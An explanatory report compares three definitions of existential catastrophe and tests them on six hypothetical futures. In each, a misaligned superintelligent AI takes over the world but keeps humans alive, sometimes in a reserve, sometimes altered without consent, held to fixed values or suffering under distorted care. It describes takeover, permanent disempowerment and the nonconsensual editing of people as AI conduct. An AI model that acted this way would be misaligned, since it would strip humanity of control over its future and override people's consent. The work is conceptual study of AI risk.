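# Is it an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI keeps humans alive? Three definitions and their verdicts

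## The question and the three kinds of definition

An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that ends humanity's future or permanently ruins it, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Philosophers and AI researchers use both terms for the worst possible results of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. They disagree about which events qualify, and the disagreement matters most for outcomes that destroy a great deal but leave people alive.

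In one such outcome, an AI far more capable than any human takes control of the world. It does not share human values, but its many aims include a slight preference for free people getting what they want, so it leaves the Earth to humanity. Ten billion people live there in good health. They marry, argue, write novels and run their own towns, and their descendants do the same for as long as the planet stays habitable. The AI owns everything beyond the Earth and uses it for purposes of no moral value, and humans can never change this arrangement. Is this an existential catastrophe?

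The example adapts a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on free people getting what they want. They think even this much kindness is unlikely, and add in a footnote that it would still be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to end up in "a terrarium" when it could have filled the stars. Someone else might find it absurd to call a future with ten billion healthy people a "catastrophe". Both sides could agree on every fact about this future and still classify it differently because they define the term differently.

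### Misalignment, takeover, disempowerment and near misses

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its makers or humanity intended. Such an AI need not be malicious. In an early example from *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligence, a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans, to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question, because its makers had mistakenly made a subgoal its highest goal.

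In a takeover, an AI gains enough power to decide what happens to the world, and humans cannot stop it. Humans might then die or survive, and Bostrom's catalogue of disasters allows for both. It lists badly programmed superintelligence among the "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, and also among the "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of humanity but that literal extinction seems unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so his view is little evidence about the odds, but it is a reason to decide how to classify outcomes in which some people survive. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,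 treats extinction as narrower than existential risk and takeover as broader, since an AI could take control and do no lasting harm.

Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's control over its collective future, whether or not people live well afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses the permanent form, in which people lose meaningful influence and any means of regaining it, and treats it separately from the death toll. The death toll cannot measure how much of the future humanity has lost, because a large, healthy population could stay disempowered forever, while the survivors of an extraordinarily deadly disaster might still rebuild.

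Whether permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe is a separate question that needs its own argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith sets out a chain of premises leading from the development of powerful AI to existential catastrophe. The last premise is that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be such a catastrophe. In a footnote he mentions ways this premise might fail. For example, the AI systems that displaced humans might be conscious and happy, or might partly share human values, in which case a universe they controlled would contain something of value. The opening example rules this out by stipulating that the AI puts the rest of the universe to no morally valuable use. In a real takeover, the AI might or might not put it to valuable use.

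A near miss is an AI whose values are close to human values but lack or distort something important. To show how a small difference in values can greatly change the outcome, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence with every human preference except the one for novelty. It would steer towards repeating the same "best" day forever. They consider the scenario implausible, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely also keep the AI from acting before they had finished.

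They also separate two conditions that people easily confuse. An AI might have all of human values but give them very little weight, or it might have only part of human values, at any weight. The AI in the opening example resembles the first kind and gives people a tiny but pleasant share of the universe. A near miss is an AI of the second kind, which might devote whole galaxies to something that is almost what people wanted.

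Either kind of AI can produce survival under flawed care, in which the AI in control keeps humans alive because it cares about them, but in a distorted way. It may want the wrong things for people or care too little about them. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online exchange of objections and replies, compares this to the situation of horses. Horses lost their economic use, but many are still around because some humans enjoy having them. Such care can still leave out freedom, since an owner who is fond of a horse decides where it lives and whether it breeds.

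### The three definitions

An extinction-only definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it brings humanity, or humanity's descendants, to a premature end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give a version of this definition as the simplest of three options and praise it as a natural division that anyone can understand. Some recent work on AI uses a similar criterion. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, catalogue scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, which allows for a few survivors.

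A potential-based definition counts extinction, and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom introduced this definition in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he restated it in terms of humanity's potential for desirable development and observed that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He called extinction the most obvious form, and also included a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

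"Potential" here means roughly the range of futures that humanity could still bring about. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described a vast cloud of possible trajectories, some of them extraordinarily good. Extinction leaves a single future in which humans make no more choices. An irrecoverable collapse leaves a small set of poor options, and a locked-in dystopia confines humanity to bad futures.

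Under an expected-value definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this definition as their preferred option. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 units and a 50% chance of one worth nothing. The expected value is 50. If an event cuts the chance of the good future to 5%, the expected value falls to 5, a loss of nine-tenths, even though the good future is still possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reasoned that potential comes in degrees, and that a definition should cover heavy losses as well as total ones.

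### Why an asteroid is an easy case and survival is a hard one

If an asteroid struck the Earth and killed everyone, all three definitions would count it as an existential catastrophe. Humanity would have no descendants, so the extinction-only definition would apply. Humanity's potential would be lost because no one would be left to choose among possible futures, and the expected value of humanity's future would fall to nothing. We can reach these verdicts without settling what makes a future good or how likely a recovery is.

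The three definitions agree here on the ordinary assumption that humanity's future is worth a great deal. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the possible definitions, points out that premature extinction is not enormously bad under some moral theories. These may include theories that give very strong priority to preventing suffering, and theories on which an outcome is bad only if it is worse for particular people. For someone who holds such a theory, the asteroid might remove little or no expected value. Bostrom's definition avoids this difficulty by counting every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if it would be benign under some theory of value.

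If people survive, the number of people alive, the range of futures open to them and the average value of those futures can change independently, so the tests measure different things. Cotton-Barratt and Ord show this with two imagined dictatorships.

In one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and the last humans die. An extinction-only definition says the catastrophe happened at the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this unsatisfactory because the worst of the damage came when the regime locked itself in, and after that the only open question was how humanity would end. Under a potential-based definition, the catastrophe happened when the regime arose.

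The other dictatorship leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, which makes the potential-based definition hard to apply. It seems wrong to deny that the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the inescapable version. But calling it one is odd if humanity does escape, because the loss was then not permanent. Under the expected-value definition, the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later, because most of the expected value is lost on the day it takes power.

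Survival under an AI adds a complication that neither dictatorship raises, because the people in the opening example live well. In Greaves's totalitarian example of a non-extinction outcome that a definition ought to capture, most future people live in very poor conditions, and readers can recognise the disaster from those lives. If the world in the opening example is a catastrophe, the reason must be something that never happens, such as the settlement of other star systems or humanity's choice of its own course, so intuitions about dictatorships cannot settle the case.

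### The word "existential"

Some people resist calling a populated world an existential catastrophe partly because "existential" sounds as though it means "about existence", and the people in that world still exist. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* lists the difference between existential catastrophe and extinction among distinctions that are arguably obvious but often overlooked.

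Greaves has some sympathy with the objection but replies that it bears only on the label. If "existential" is a poor name for the broader group of disasters, the group should ideally get a better name, but it would still need a definition. She adds that the word could be defended, since these disasters do concern the existence of a flourishing future for humanity. She keeps the term for continuity with the existing literature.

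The first part of the reply is stronger, because renaming the concept would leave all the hard questions open, including whether the reserve belongs in the same class as the asteroid. The defence of the word is weaker, because almost any loss concerns the existence of something and would therefore count as existential. The term's history also supports the broad reading, at least as a description of how specialists use the term. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called existential risks "terminal" and explained that a terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. His examples for a single person included a lifetime prison sentence, which the prisoner survives.

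Listeners outside the field cannot be expected to know this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe "existential risk" as jargon and recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what the speaker means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly reserves "extinction risk" for the biological end of the species and uses "existential risk" for the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's future potential. It separates the terms so that an argument does not shift unnoticed from the plausible claim that AI may do serious harm to the much stronger claim that it may eliminate humanity or permanently curtail its future.

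### The order of work

Futures in which an AI keeps humans alive are best classified in a fixed order, because the later judgements depend on the earlier ones. The first step is to describe who is alive, how they live, what they can still change, and what the AI does with everything else. "Humans survive" is too vague a description, because it covers futures ranging from a comfortable reserve to a world in which most survivors would be better off never having lived.

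The extinction test comes next because it is the only one of the three that needs no theory of what makes a future good. Bostrom notes that judging a technologically mature future to be hopelessly flawed requires a value judgement, so anyone applying the other two tests must estimate the value of what survives before saying how much has been lost. The potential-based test is then met if the loss is both drastic and permanent. The expected-value test compares the future's expected value before and after the takeover, accounting for probabilities such as the chance that humans one day regain control.

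This report leaves the choice among the definitions until last. A forecaster who asks experts for a probability, a government that warns the public, and a foundation that divides money among research projects need different things from the term. Someone who starts by choosing the definition that gives their preferred verdict will have trouble noticing what would count as an existential catastrophe under the others.

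## Describing how the survivors live

Researchers disagree about which outcomes count as human survival. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave rough odds that an AI would kill most people after a takeover, but he did not count two kinds of outcome as killing. In one, the AI preserves everyone's brains in cold storage and revives the people later. In the other, it lets everyone live a normal lifespan but does not continue human civilisation after them, so humanity is extinct within about a century. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he would still say it had killed us if it built an optimised "facsimile" of humanity.

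A description of the outcome must include six facts for a reader to classify it: who survives and in what form, how well they live, what they control, what share of resources they have, whether anyone can undo the arrangement, and what the AI does with everything else.

### What to record

Survivors may keep the bodies they were born with, or they may be uploads (computer simulations of particular people's brains) or a new population that the AI creates long after everyone now alive has died. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will probably live on comfortably with a tiny share of the universe's resources. Its definition of "the future of humanity" covers all the minds and developments that originate in present-day civilisation, so few or none of those minds need be biological humans in the distant future.

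A commenter on the essay describes a version that takes especially few resources. A superintelligence could let everyone die, keep genetic data and internet archives, and restart humanity from them when convenient, beginning with a society of AIs that pretend to be human. The commenter accepts that this kills the people now living, but maintains that it preserves the future of humanity. Another commenter writes that even a mind reconstructed from his own frozen brain would be more like a twin brother than himself. A description should therefore record separately whether the people now alive survive and whether humanity does.

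An average can hide large differences in how well the survivors live. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that separates people so that they cannot kill each other and grants each person's wishes within an energy budget. Only the most cautious and thoughtful people avoid ruining their minds or their lives. In another example, the AI digitises everyone's brains, puts them in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first people to master that world rule it as dictators until the stars die out. Because humans do the harm in that world, saying that the AI does not mistreat anyone would be true but badly misleading.

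Control is harder to define. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) discusses how people could lose power permanently even if they could still switch AIs off. A commenter, Davidmanheim, objected that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people have now, and that this control is poorly defined. At the least, one should distinguish a person's control over their own life from humanity's control over its collective future. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) uses this distinction to argue that rule by AIs might change little for most people, because almost all individuals already live with decisions they cannot influence. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* adds that people do not lose influence over their own actions merely because something else foresees those actions or carries them out.

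Both points are reasonable, but they concern individuals. At present, some humans make the largest decisions and other humans can replace them. After a permanent takeover, no human can do either, however freely people choose their jobs and friends. The AI might also shape what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that lets humanity grow and change but pushes the changes towards its own odd preferences. People in that world might get whatever they choose but have no say in what they come to want.

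The survivors' share of resources should be given as a number, or at least as an object of known size, because "a tiny share" covers an enormous range. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the reachable universe at about 4 billion galaxies. If resources are spread evenly among them, a millionth is 4,000 galaxies and a billionth is four, while Earth is a single planet in one galaxy. The size of the share affects even people who live well, because the amount of matter they have limits how much computation they can do. According to the essay, this limit stops individuals from ever reaching the level of the strongest AIs, and in the very distant future it also restricts how long people and civilisations can last.

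Judging whether an arrangement is permanent requires specifying who could change it, how likely they are to succeed, and by when. According to the essay, humanity's chance to secure a larger share comes during a transitional period, while the AIs still lack an overwhelming advantage. So a takeover might be reversible for ten years and then become irreversible.

The last fact to describe is what happens beyond Earth. In his 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares writes that he would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun, even if he struggled to understand it. He expects instead a bleak universe with no fun or wonder of any sort. Life on Earth could be the same in both futures, so a description of Earth alone would not distinguish them.

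### The six cases

Cases 1 to 4 adapt examples from different parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement. Only Case 3 comes from their list of ways an AI might care about humanity "a tiny bit" with bad results. They offer that list as illustrations ("They aren't predictions") and expect that an AI would not start down this path at all, or would take a much weirder route if it did. The cases are useful for testing definitions whether or not they are likely.

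**Case 1, the reserve,** is the opening example, in which healthy, free humans permanently have about the Earth's resources and the AI uses all other resources for nothing of moral value. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts a similar future, but does not tie the human share to a single planet.

**Case 2, altered humans.** The AI changes the survivors, without their consent, to suit its own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to conservationists, who want to preserve nature but might, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony. An AI with a similar drive might preserve humanity but edit it to be "more palatable".

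**Case 3, fixed values.** The AI governs humanity by the values of the 2020s forever, even if they fit badly once people have had tens of thousands of years to grow wiser. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* points out that handing power even to an AI perfectly aligned with today's values would freeze those values forever. Since people in the 2020s disagree widely, the AI would also have to choose which of their values to enforce.

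**Case 4, one missing value.** A vast civilisation has everything that humans value except novelty, so the same best day repeats forever. A full description would include whether the inhabitants remember the previous days. If they do, they may be desperately bored. If the AI erases their memories each night, they may enjoy every day, but the AI is then altering them.

**Case 5, suffering.** The AI's distorted care gives most survivors lives so bad that it would have been better for them never to have existed.

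**Case 6, a way out.** This is the same as Case 1, except that humans have some chance of regaining control, 1% in one version and 30% in the other. The case resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's dictatorship with a slight chance of escape, but here people live well in the meantime.

### How care can cause suffering

An AI that cares about people could still make them miserable, and a toy example shows the most extreme way this could happen. Suppose programmers give an AI a perfect mathematical description of human values, V, and instruct it to make V as large as possible, but an error reverses the sign. The AI now maximises −V, that is, it makes V as small as possible, and it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. An AI that had learnt nothing about human values could not aim at their opposite, whereas a more accurate description of those values lets an AI aim more precisely at their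 opposite and so makes the result worse.

Humans sometimes make this kind of error in ordinary writing. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that an email from hackers was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His nearly correct reply let the hackers into the account, which gibberish would not have done.

In a less extreme example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Because the AI is not trying to cause suffering, there would be much less suffering per unit of resources than in the first example, but the number of minds could still be astronomical. In Case 5, the AI makes the same mistake with the survivors, managing their minds and surroundings according to a false idea of what is good for them.

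An AI with nearly human values (a near miss) might cause more suffering than an AI with no interest in humans, because the indifferent AI would have less reason to make humanlike minds. But the indifferent AI could also cause more suffering, since it might simulate people in unbearable pain whenever this helped with some other task, while the near miss might at least avoid the worst forms of agony.

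### Would slight care give people a small good share?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano give reasons to expect that an AI that cared even slightly about humans would keep them alive, and perhaps living well. The essay starts from how humans treat animals. Farm animals suffer because farmers extract value from them, and endangered species die out when they are expensive or awkward to preserve. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. Once its advantage was large enough, it could also keep them safe and comfortable with a trivial share of its resources.

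The argument then requires only a little goodwill from the AI. The essay compares this to the reluctance humans would probably feel about letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with little effort. AIs might acquire this much goodwill from training on human writing, or from only partly successful attempts at alignment. The AI would still have a reason to withhold matter, which stays scarce however good its technology becomes. The essay therefore predicts that the survivors would live comfortably on a very small share of it.

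In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. With so little to gain, even a faint preference about humans would determine what the AI did with them. He and Soares discussed the subject again in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, where Christiano argued that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and that this makes it hard to be confident that AIs would not.

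Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's other preferences modify a small preference, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them in some ways. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in the way Christiano meant. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world. But if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. This would help the fish, but it would also turn them into something he liked better.

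Christiano answered that ordinary people who discovered that some creatures hated their help would try another way of helping. He allowed that some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, might "help" others in ways the recipients found as bad as murder, but he thought this unusual. Respecting someone's preferences normally involves respecting their autonomy. Another participant said that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species can leave it alone.

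Soares did not think good intentions and consent were enough. People's preferences are inconsistent, so they might agree to every step in a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He said that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might permanently commit themselves to them if they had the power. During the exchange, though, he moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. This brought the two men a little closer on whether people would survive, but they still disagreed about what would become of them.

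A commenter also asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its concern to protecting weak creatures would not give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power. Christiano accepted that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflicted with their preferences. He had been arguing only against the claim that it would not care about them at all.

That concession weakens the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few resources. If keeping people alive takes almost no resources, so does editing them, and a faint wish to edit them could be just as decisive as a faint wish to leave them in peace. The argument is good evidence against indifference but much weaker evidence for the comfortable reserve. Yudkowsky and Soares, for their part, show that slight care could take many bad forms, but not that those forms are probable. Training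 might favour one of the few good forms, since people reward AI systems for doing what they ask. Much depends on whether respect for people's own wishes is simple for an AI to acquire, as Christiano's argument suggests, or a narrow target that training would probably miss.

### An accurate description that misleads

The description "ten billion humans survive in good health" could be true of Case 2, but it also fits Case 1, and a reader would naturally assume that the survivors were people much like themselves. Suppose the AI has removed the survivors' wish for independence. Health statistics would not show the change, and a survey might find the survivors more content than people today, because they would not miss a freedom they no longer wanted.

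The description has to include what the AI altered. If the AI gave everyone immunity to malaria, many people would call the change medicine, though they might object that they weren't asked. If it replaced their memories, loyalties and personalities, Soares's word "facsimile" would fit, and it would be doubtful whether the original people had survived. In the table's version of Case 2, which lies between these extremes, the survivors keep their memories and families but have lost their wish for independence and most of their curiosity.

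The sources leave some other details open, so the table relies on assumptions about them. In Cases 2 and 5, humans have the same resources as in Case 1. In Case 3, humanity has most of the reachable universe, so that any loss comes from the fixed values rather than a lack of space. A larger version of Case 5, in which the AI created similar people on other worlds, would contain far more suffering.

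| Case | Who survives | How they live | What they control | Their resources | Can anyone undo it? | What the AI does with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reserve | Unaltered humans and their descendants | In good health and freedom | Their own lives and local affairs | About the Earth's | No | Nothing of moral value |
| 2. Altered humans | Humans without a wish for independence and with little curiosity | Healthy and content | Daily choices, but not the wishes behind them | About the Earth's | No | Nothing of moral value |
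| 3. Fixed values | Unaltered humans and their descendants | Well by the standards of the 2020s, with growing frustration | Whatever those values allow, but not their moral development | Most of the reachable universe | No | Little is left over; the AI enforces the values |
| 4. One missing value | A vast population with humanlike minds | Each day is excellent and the same as the last | Nothing that would change the pattern | Most of the reachable universe | No | Little is left over; the AI runs the civilisation |
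| 5. Suffering | Humans under mistaken care | Most have lives worse than no life | Almost nothing | About the Earth's | No | Nothing of moral value |
| 6. A way out | As in Case 1 | As in Case 1 | As in Case 1, with a chance of regaining collective control | About the Earth's, unless they regain control | A 1% or a 30% chance | Nothing of moral value, unless humans regain control |

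## Applying an extinction-only definition

Anyone who applies an extinction-only definition has to decide whose extinction counts. In the simplest version, the only existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves starts from this version and finds two faults in it.

One fault is that the definition counts every extinction, and humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. If people lasted as long as physics allows, their end would give nobody a reason to act differently. She therefore counts only premature extinction.

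The definition's other fault is the word "species". If humans evolved for a million years into what biologists would classify as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, even though no family line had ended. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the end of existence of our descendants". The evolved population descends from us, so their definition doesn't count the change as a catastrophe. But they do not define "descendants". Children qualify, and so presumably does a species that evolved from ours. It is much less clear whether the word covers uploads, people whom an AI grows from stored DNA, or the AI itself, which humans built.

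Greaves replaces ancestry with two properties. She thinks humans are special among the Earth's species because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and because their intelligence lets them build technology, support larger populations at higher living standards and perhaps settle other worlds. If genetically enhanced people, AIs or a mutated competitor species with the same properties took over from humans, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She also rejects the phrase "life on Earth", because people who moved to equally good homes on other planets would have lost nothing of moral importance. But she requires the life to have originated on Earth, because otherwise the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would stop human extinction from counting as an existential catastrophe. Her final version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating,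 intelligent, sentient life".

### A sentient AI that kills everyone

Each of these changes is reasonable, but together they have an odd result. Suppose an AI takes over, kills every human and carries on alone. The AI is intelligent and originated on Earth. If it is also sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad, then Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life continues, and the killing of all humans is not an existential catastrophe. The verdict is the same even if the AI is miserable, because the wording does not require it to be happy.

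Greaves accepts part of this result, since she holds that replacement by the right kind of successor need not be a catastrophe. In a footnote she adds that even an AI with no experiences of its own could kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe, if it then created large numbers of beings with very good lives. She ultimately wants many such beings to exist throughout the long future.

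Survival is a poor guide to whether a future meets that standard of value. The miserable machine passes the survival test but fails the standard. The AI without experiences could meet the standard, even though no intelligent, sentient life from Earth would exist between the last human death and the creation of the new beings.

Greaves's version is also hard to apply because there is no agreed test for sentience in machines. Two people could agree that every human was dead and still disagree about whether extinction had occurred. Going back to "our descendants", and reading it as biological descendants, would settle that dispute, but it would also classify a slow and entirely voluntary replacement of humans by other beings as an existential catastrophe, a result she wanted to avoid.

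### Verdicts on the six cases

Most of the six cases are easy to classify because humans are clearly alive in them. Ten billion people live in the reserve of Case 1, so the takeover is not an existential catastrophe under any of the three versions. The verdict is the same for Case 6 whether the chance of regaining control is 1% or 30%, because that chance doesn't affect whether anyone is alive. Humans also survive in Case 3, where they have most of the reachable universe and may be more numerous than ever.

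Case 5 is not an existential catastrophe under this definition either, even though its misery is lasting and most of its inhabitants would have been better off never existing. A painless end to humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

The vast population in Case 4 has humanlike minds, but the description leaves open whether its members descend from present-day people or were made by the AI after the last human died. If the AI made them, the human species is extinct, but whether our descendants are extinct depends on whether manufactured minds count as descendants. Greaves's version gives a clear "no", because the new inhabitants are intelligent and sentient.

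In Case 2, the AI has removed the survivors' wish for independence and most of their curiosity. Are they still human? The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, wrote a test that helps here. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated threats to humanity, and some questions concerned the year of human extinction and the number of people still to be born. As Bridget Williams explains in a summary of the results, a biological creature counted as human for those questions if it met any one of three conditions:

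- it descends from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births;
- it could mate with the humans of 2022 and produce viable offspring;
- at least half of an imaginary panel of 100 randomly chosen biology professors would identify it as *Homo*.

The altered survivors meet the first condition no matter how much the AI changes their minds, and their children will too. Uploads fail the test because they are not biological.

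It is harder to say whether the survivors are still the same people. If a deep enough change to someone's character ends that person's life, the AI has in effect killed ten billion people and put ten billion others in their bodies. Even this would not obviously be extinction. Everyone alive today will be dead in a little over a century, but that won't be extinction if other humans have replaced them. Case 2 counts as extinction only if the altered people are so different that the originals are dead and the replacements do not continue humanity.

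### When altering people counts as killing them

Greenblatt's definitions in the 2025 Redwood Research notes come close to that result. He counts a person as dead if someone modifies them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or worse. He also counts them as dead if the change turns them into an extremely different person, for example by giving them wildly different preferences that lead them to behave very differently. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of it. He counts uploading someone without consent as death too, unless they would be fine with it on reflection.

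"Literal human extinction" then means that the AI takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover. Greenblatt excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He also does not count humans the AI later simulates or creates who do not really derive from people now living. He uses these definitions in guessing that extinction would follow about a quarter of takeovers.

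Suppose the AI in Case 2 gives every living person a new set of desires in a single night. If the change is drastic enough, all ten billion people have died and humanity is extinct, even though their bodies are still alive. In the milder version described earlier, people keep their memories and families, and the verdict will differ from person to person. Someone who has spent their life fighting for self-government might consider the change as bad as death, while someone who was never very curious and never minded taking orders might hardly notice it. Extinction requires every human to be dead, so if the change amounts to death for 99% of people, humanity is not extinct because 100 million people are still alive.

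The definitions don't make clear how to treat children born after the alteration. Such a child has never had other preferences, so nobody has modified it, and it derives from people now living. One could reasonably describe Case 2 as an extinction followed by the birth of new humans, or say that the births show humanity never went extinct. The 300-year limit is also odd, because an AI that made the same changes gradually over 400 years would not have caused extinction in Greenblatt's sense.

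Greenblatt's test and the forecasting tournament's test can give opposite answers about the same population, because his depends on what happens to persons and the tournament's on whether a biological lineage continues. If every survivor agreed to become an upload, Greenblatt would count them all as alive, but no humans would be left under the tournament's test. If the AI rewired everyone's brain against their will, Greenblatt would count them all as dead, even though the tournament's test would still count ten billion humans. A forecaster who reports a probability of "extinction" without choosing between these tests could mean either.

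The table gives the verdict on the takeover itself in each case, leaving aside what happens to the survivors in the distant future.

| Case | Extinction of the human species | End of our descendants | Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Greenblatt's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reserve | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Altered humans | No, unless the changes produce a new species | No | No | Yes, if the change amounts to death for every person |
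| 3. Fixed values | No | No | No | No |
| 4. One missing value | Only if the AI made the population after the last human died | If the AI made the population, it depends on whether such minds are descendants | No | Only if the takeover led to the death of every human within 300 years |
| 5. Suffering | No | No | No | No, because some people escape the worst |
| 6. A way out | No | No | No | No |

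In Case 5, Greenblatt's verdict also depends on how the AI causes the suffering. People count as dead if the AI alters their minds and they would consider the result as bad as death. They count as alive if it only makes their surroundings unbearable, though he acknowledges separately that outcomes other than death can be as bad as death or worse.

### How few survivors are too few

Forecasters sometimes count an event as extinction even if a few people survive it. Rose Hadshar reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 or 2100. A lesser category, catastrophe, was defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years.

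An AI that kept 4,000 people in a comfortable enclosure and killed everyone else would therefore have caused extinction under the tournament's definition, while one that kept 6,000 would have caused only a catastrophe. After the tournament, the organisers surveyed some of the same forecasters about human extinction by 2100 or 2200 without giving a threshold. A forecaster who expected an enclosure of 4,000 people should have counted that outcome as extinction in the tournament but, taking the word literally, not in the survey.

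A low headcount is evidence of coming extinction only when nobody is looking after the survivors. That is the case in most disasters, so a population threshold is sensible for them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, explains that for humans to go extinct, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leave the remainder unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A few thousand people scattered across the world after a nuclear war might well be in that position. But the 4,000 people in the enclosure have a powerful AI that wants to keep them alive. It can feed them, cure their diseases and prevent inbreeding, so they might survive as long as ten billion people would.

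The threshold can also miss an extinction that is already certain. If an AI made everyone infertile in 2090 but otherwise treated them well, billions of people would still be alive in 2100, and the tournament's question would resolve as "no". Greenblatt's 300-year window would include this case. It would also include an outcome he had earlier declined to count as killing, in which the people now alive are the last generation.

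### The case for a narrow definition

Despite these borderline cases, an extinction-only definition is easier to apply than its rivals. Two people with opposite views about what makes life worth living can agree that there are ten billion people in the reserve. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, and she observes that the only existing definitions of this kind are based on extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that such a definition might have advantages, and she considers two. A descriptive term might be more welcome in scientific settings that discourage value judgements. A descriptive definition also works differently when people disagree about values.

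Greaves is not persuaded that either point is decisive. Scientists can study a particular event, such as a permanent seizure of power with the help of AI, without building a judgement about it into their work. Disagreement about values also remains under either definition. People using a descriptive definition agree on which events are existential catastrophes but argue about how bad they are, while people using an evaluative one agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but argue about which events qualify. She does not think either definition is clearly better for discussion.

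The definitions in the table are also less descriptive than they look. "Premature" requires some idea of how long humanity could have lasted, and "sentient" requires a view about consciousness. Greenblatt's account of death depends on what each person would consider as bad as dying. It handles Case 2 more sensibly than a headcount does, but only because it includes people's own values.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, give a more political argument for keeping extinction separate. They object that the usual definitions of existential risk depend on a contested ideal future, in which technologically enhanced beings spread through space and total well-being is as large as possible. They point out that, under Bostrom's definition, existential catastrophes include both a nuclear war that soon killed everyone and a billion years of sustainable, equitable human life without major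 technological progress. They expect many people to find this grouping strange. In their view, scholars who use it are building the values of a small and powerful minority into research that concerns everyone.

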